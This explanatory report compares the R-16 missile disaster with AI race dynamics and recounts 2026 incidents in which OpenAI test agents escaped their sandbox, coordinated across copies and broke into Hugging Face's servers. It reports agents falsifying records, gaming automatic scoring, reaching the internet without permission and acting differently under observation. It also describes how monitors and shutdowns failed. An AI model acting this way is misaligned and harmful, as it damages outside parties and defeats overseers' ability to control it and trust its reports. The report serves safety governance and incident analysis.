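Developers who are already going about as fast as they can are an exception. They can't turn a safety breakthrough into more speed, so it always reduces the risk. Small advances in safety may therefore help most where developers are careless, while cautious developers may respond to them by taking less care.

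Racing can also reduce the amount of safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if competition doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. They therefore know less about safety by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

Going slowly also carries risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger that builds up each month a system is in use from the danger added by each step to a more capable system. A slower developer takes each step with more knowledge but spends longer at each level. The R-16's crew faced similar dangers. Once its membranes had burst, the missile became less fit to fly each day it stood on the pad, but launching it meant using untested equipment.

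### How well the R-16 fits

The R-16 program had a deadline and rivals at home and abroad. Being behind may have added to the pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose the unsafe option more often when trailing, though players in a laboratory game don't put anyone's life at risk.

Disaster in the 2013 model ruins every team, but the fire at Tyuratam harmed almost only the program's own people and left American missiles untouched. *To regulate or not* (2019) is closer to the Soviet case, because in its basic model only the developer that ignores precautions bears the risk. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) is also closer, because an unsafe move takes a company 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but a bad draw at the end can wipe out that company's own winnings.

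One change to the 2013 model shows what difference this makes. Suppose a disaster destroys only the winner's project and leaves the prize to the other team. A runner-up that holds back then gets 1 if the leader fails and 1 − *e* if it succeeds, or 1 − *se* on average. It overtakes only if

*s* − Δ > 1 − *se*, or equivalently *s* > (1 + Δ) / (1 + *e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can now maintain a safety level of 0.6, three times as high as before, because its rival has a reason to wait for the leader to fail. By this reasoning, the R-16's managers should have been more careful than developers whose accidents would hurt everyone.

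The model assumes that each team knows its own safety level, *s*, exactly and accepts the risk on purpose. This rules out the likeliest explanation for the Nedelin catastrophe, which is that people misjudged the danger. Nedelin sat beside the missile because he thought it was safe. The model also treats a team as a single person, but the soldiers who died on the pad had no part in choosing the launch date.

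The most serious objection to race models is that safety and speed don't always compete. The formula *c* − *s* assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Many people accept this for AI. For example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a fact that developing AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier. But a commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 paper, suggested that teams might have to be safe in some respects for their systems to be effective at all. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* says that such a trade-off describes some future situations very well and others poorly. Where it describes them poorly, the amount of usefulness lost to a precaution may explain less than half of whether the precaution is politically feasible.

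Race models can be defended on the grounds that any sensible team first takes the precautions that require no sacrifice, so the trade-off begins with the rest. Trager and his co-authors describe a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety, and a team on that curve can't improve one without giving up some of the other. The R-16's crew was far from the curve, since resetting the sequencer at a safer moment would have taken almost no extra time. Draining the missile the evening before would have been safer but would have delayed the launch. Race models describe that decision fairly well, but they explain little about the timing of the sequencer reset.

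## Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alerted staff to unexpected activity during a security test of its AI models. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later the models broke into another company's systems. AI developers work under schedule pressure much like that at Tyuratam, and OpenAI tightened its rules on stopping a test only after the break-in. But stopping a test has far milder consequences for AI developers than it would have had for the R-16's managers, and AI developers have published much more about what went wrong. Their position is worse in that their accidents can harm people and companies that had no part in the test.

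### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which are models that work through a task on their own using tools such as a web browser. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI also switched off some of their usual safeguards so that the results would show their full ability.

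OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

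OpenAI set out the main dates in its own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
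| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the security tests with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack |

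The R-16's managers also carried on after a clear warning: charges in the missile had gone off without a command the evening before the fire. Nedelin knew about those faults, whereas the leaders in charge of incident response at OpenAI still did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating, by the company's own account. Responders had seen this in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

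The test also contained a hazard that somebody could have found in advance. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. On 8 May, an agent that could not complete a task had already tried to get around its restrictions. Anyone doing a hazard analysis in June could have started by asking what a persistent agent does with an impossible task, and found an answer in the May records.

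### Schedule pressure

AI developers have no national holiday as a deadline, but they watch one another's releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. When the company cancelled the release, the blogger thezvi welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* and complained that the release cycle had become too fast.

California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents involving a loss of control and a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are one side's claims. OpenAI has itself complained about competitive pressure. In a proposal for shared safety standards, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued that companies should be able to take more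 precautions without falling behind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reports that the company described its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

Some precautions slow a developer down every day. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of computers, it can then do only

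1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83

of the work it could do without monitoring. A rival with the same computers and no monitoring could do a fifth more. This is the trade-off that race models assume, although OpenAI notes that the overhead varies a lot between tasks.

Developers have sometimes paused training or cancelled a model, which is the strongest evidence that they can resist this pressure. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the weakest example. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He was probably right, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, and ordinary quality control might have led to the same decision. The pauses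 in training are better evidence, because they delayed models whose dangers customers might never have seen.

Anthropic's record is mixed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes earlier company policies that set conditions for halting development if precautions were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic removed such a pledge from its own policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Yet that summer it halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which the company said was unrelated to any safety incident.

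So a company can pause without having promised to. But these pauses don't show what Anthropic would do if it were behind, which is the situation its new policy exempts. In September thezvi judged that Anthropic had a clear enough edge to hold back new models. Anthropic has not yet publicly faced a choice as hard as NASA's in 1961, when NASA accepted von Braun's request for an extra test flight without having such a lead.

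### What it costs to stop

The R-16's managers would have lost a missile and at least a month by stopping, but an AI model does not deteriorate during a pause. Engineers can save a copy, halt the work and resume from the same point.

OpenAI has since made halting research jobs very fast. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, a system from which every research job must get permission before a model produces any output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a job's output ends within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to stop it. If Control Room itself breaks down, it refuses all requests, a kind of protection that the R-16's control system lacked.

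The main burden of a pause is keeping work stopped. OpenAI wrote that securing its research after the break-in had caused "great cost and delays", and many jobs were still on hold in mid-August. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic varied widely in length and scope.

| Company and date in 2026 | What it paused or cancelled | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Security tests, after agents took over an internal service | About 2 days |
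| OpenAI, from 25 July | Training and use of the research model behind the break-in | Open-ended |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
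| Anthropic, by December | First stage of training for new models | 6 weeks |

In mid-August OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks.

The inequality used for the R-16 can be applied roughly to the decision on 27 June. Stopping the test for as long as OpenAI did a week later would have taken about two days, while the break-in contributed to a two-week pause. A manager who cared only about lost time should therefore have continued only if the chance of a break-in was below 2/14, or about 14 per cent, compared with nearly 30 per cent for the R-16.

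Even 14 per cent is too high, because losing a day of one security test sets OpenAI back much less than losing a day of training its main models, and because the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. But the break-in was only one of OpenAI's two reasons for the August pause. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own risk policy. Still, stopping in June would have set OpenAI back so little that even a small chance of a break-in would have justified it.

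Cancelling a model also wastes less than cancelling a missile. OpenAI hoped to use the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for further training.

### Who can stop a run

Titov, the officer who wanted to drain the R-16, had to persuade the two men with the most to gain from an early flight. Since the break-in, OpenAI has given some of its staff more power to stop work than Titov had. In June, the responders needed a reason to stop the test. Now, when the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

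A real incident soon tested the new arrangement. On 20 September a model in training got onto the internet and consulted another company's chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) ("OpenAI strengthens isolation of AIs after improper internet access"), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. The automatic shutdown had failed, which confused the staff.

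The staff had noticed the danger and had the power to stop the run, and nobody seems to have overruled an objection, so authority was not the main problem. They also had an automatic system that should have stopped the run for them, and people who expect a machine to stop the work may wait for it. Control Room, which came seven weeks later, deals with the mechanical side of this failure. The company also needs to make clear who acts when the automatic system doesn't.

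Larger decisions go to senior managers. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September, the reviewers of a training run's safety include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training") that each of them can veto the run. Someone from another team must first look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer.

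The R-16's State Commission would have benefited from both rules. Sokolov told a marshal in person that he was concerned about the crowded pad, and the marshal called him a coward. A duty to write down objections would have made his harder to dismiss. However, everyone with a veto at OpenAI works for the company that wants the model, just as every member of the commission at Tyuratam had a stake in the flight. OpenAI tries to offset this conflict of interest by holding the senior leader of each run accountable for its safety in performance reviews. Whether that works depends on how much the same reviews reward speed.

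Outsiders have gained access but not a veto, at least under the terms ITPro describes, so like the Fletcher Committee they depend on others to act on what they find. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside. METR, for example, will assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

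### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI was open about the break-in by the standards of almost any industry, but Hugging Face reported it first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion, told law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days later, one day after making the connection. It published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's.

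METR's investigation was more independent than Brezhnev's inquiry, whose members included men responsible for the missile. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI also chose the period under study, could remove non-public information from the report, and allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' recorded reasoning. METR writes that the unexplained redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, which affected some of its drafting choices. Its researchers had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they had to leave much of the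 analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

METR's outside view still changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Using tasks with unpublished solutions could help if the agents were after answers, but it would do little to stop agents from looking for weaknesses in the scoring.

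METR did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes, which were outside the scope of its work. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigations that would trace bad behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Brezhnev's commission was free to examine planned fixes, but outsiders could not check its work.

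Disclosure was slower when no victim had gone public. In June 2026 OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It had informed Hugging Face on the same day it found evidence of a link. OpenAI may have needed the time to check what had happened, since it was searching millions of old records. But an affected government needs an early warning more than a complete one, just as the doctors at Tyuratam needed the name of the poison before the investigation of the fire was finished.

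OpenAI disclosed the September incident sooner, five days after it happened, although nobody outside the company had reported it. It also paused training, for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. These notices suggest that OpenAI was catching up on incidents it had missed. That is better than hiding them, but the incidents had apparently gone unnoticed for some time.

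Openness may help competitors more than it did in the missile race, because AI companies share suppliers. ITPro reported in a headline that misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from a single testing firm, Irregular. When one of these companies explains its accident, the others can check for the same mistake.

### Who bears the losses

AI developers can absorb failed models even more easily than the R-16 program absorbed failed flights. A model that misbehaves in a test still exists after the test, so engineers can study, retrain or delete it.

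But the break-in damaged Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The agents reached 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, rebuild the affected machines and replace its access credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

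Missiles were flight-tested over empty country, so their failures happened away from the people who built them. A failed AI test can harm outsiders if the computer running it is connected to the internet. The developer then bears only part of the loss, through delays, repairs and lawsuits, and has less reason to prevent it than a company that bears the full loss. Hugging Face's losses were small enough to repair, but the same kind of access to a hospital or a power grid could have injured people.

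### The case for gradual deployment

Developers have a serious argument for learning as they go. Releasing a model in stages exposes it to situations nobody thought to test and limits the harm while developers fix what goes wrong. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three stages: isolated research, use by OpenAI's employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

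OpenAI has some evidence that this works. After a model misbehaved in limited internal use, engineers replayed some of the same situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is an easier form of fly-fix-fly because engineers can rerun a failure as often as they like, while Korolev's engineers could fly each R-7 only once.

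However, a replay can only contain failures that somebody has already noticed. Similarly, thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team, however skilled, can find all of a model's abilities and risks before release as the internet will afterwards. This supports gradual deployment, since some faults will appear only in use. He concludes, more cautiously, that developers should set their limits well below the danger they can demonstrate.

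Fly-fix-fly also depends on accurate records. A failed missile sometimes sends back confusing measurements, but AI agents can falsify their records in order to pass a test. METR found that agents had successfully falsified something in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, though they may refer to different kinds of record.

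Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In its September guidelines, OpenAI tells its staff to track this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a model behaves well only under observation, a long series of good results could give developers the same false confidence that Nedelin had in the R-16.

Some failures might be impossible to repair. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system with the right aims could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. People might also lose control slowly. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that competition will push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because doing so is more effective at each step. Gradual deployment would give little warning of this, since every stage would look like a success.

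The Fletcher Committee objected to waiting for experience with Minuteman for the same reason. This objection does not rule out gradual deployment for ordinary faults, such as a coding assistant that deletes the wrong file, but it is hard to know which kind of failure will come next. OpenAI's largest known accident happened during isolated research, which should have been the safest stage, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. This fits the Fletcher Committee's warning about tests with safeguards removed.

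OpenAI's later experiments suggest how much the missing safeguards mattered. When a model ran with the instructions and software that customers' models use, its tendency to attack computer systems in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but engineers improved the monitoring after they knew what to look for, and in June staff received an alert and let the test continue.

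### Safety cases and the law

After the break-in, OpenAI moved towards prior hazard analysis. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the run is safe enough. It would have to cover how the model learns to behave, how the sandbox contains it and how monitors watch it. If engineers find a new weakness that undermines the argument, they have to be ready to pause every run that relies on that argument.

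Six weeks later OpenAI required every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, according to Raj. That is quick progress, but the standard for approval could be strict or loose. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, although the company's November policy added reviews for later stages.

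*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for advanced AI with those in older safety-critical industries, where developers argue that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. OpenAI has to make this argument earlier, while the system is still changing. Missile designers knew what they were about to launch, but a training run is meant to produce abilities the model does not yet have.

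The Air Force's contracts required its contractors to analyse hazards. Most of OpenAI's new rules are promises to itself, which it can change, as Anthropic changed its pledge. The agreements with outside evaluators support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, but the accord is voluntary too.

AI developers have some legally binding duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on the makers of the most capable models, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers advanced models, does not take effect until 1 January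 2027.

The distinction between binding and voluntary rules mattered in the July break-in. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match the Californian and European requirements. It applies the framework to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade human oversight. The model behind most of the break-in was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release, so it was at the edge of the framework's scope. The R-16 was also at its most dangerous before it entered service.

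OpenAI now wants mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, as Lehane (2026) argues on its behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A binding rule would make caution less of a disadvantage, because rivals would have to follow it too. But Altman and Brockman's later proposal leaves open who would enforce any limits. They would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts text, which is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

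### Copies and unlisted hazards

Each R-16 was a separate machine, and a fault in one could destroy only that missile and its surroundings. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has one chance in a thousand of finding a gap in its sandbox, independently of the others. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70,

or about 70 per cent. If the agents can communicate, the rest don't need to find the gap themselves. A safeguard that looks excellent for one agent can therefore be poor for a crowd of them.

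Copies also make a model harder to stop, because a developer can halt a known job in seconds but may need days to find every job. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the break-in. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

The hazards of an AI agent are harder to list than those of the R-16 rocket. The reconstructed fault tree for the R-16 has five basic events, each true or false, which gives 32 combinations. An engineer with an accurate wiring diagram could check them all in an afternoon. An agent can write new software and combine tools in ways its developers have not considered, so nobody can list everything it might do. Developers have no agreed method for listing an AI system's hazards, and a safety case covers only the hazards that have been listed.

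Engineers can still start with an unwanted event and work backwards, as Bell's did. If the event is that an agent in training reaches the internet, they can remove the connections without predicting everything the agent might do with them. OpenAI did roughly this when it resumed training in October without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had kept a few connections for tasks such as logging and had its own agents attack them, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one.

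OpenAI fixed those faults before resuming training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several more vulnerabilities. OpenAI's research computers still have the connections they need to operate, according to Exame, so the remaining protection depends on software that future models may be better at attacking.
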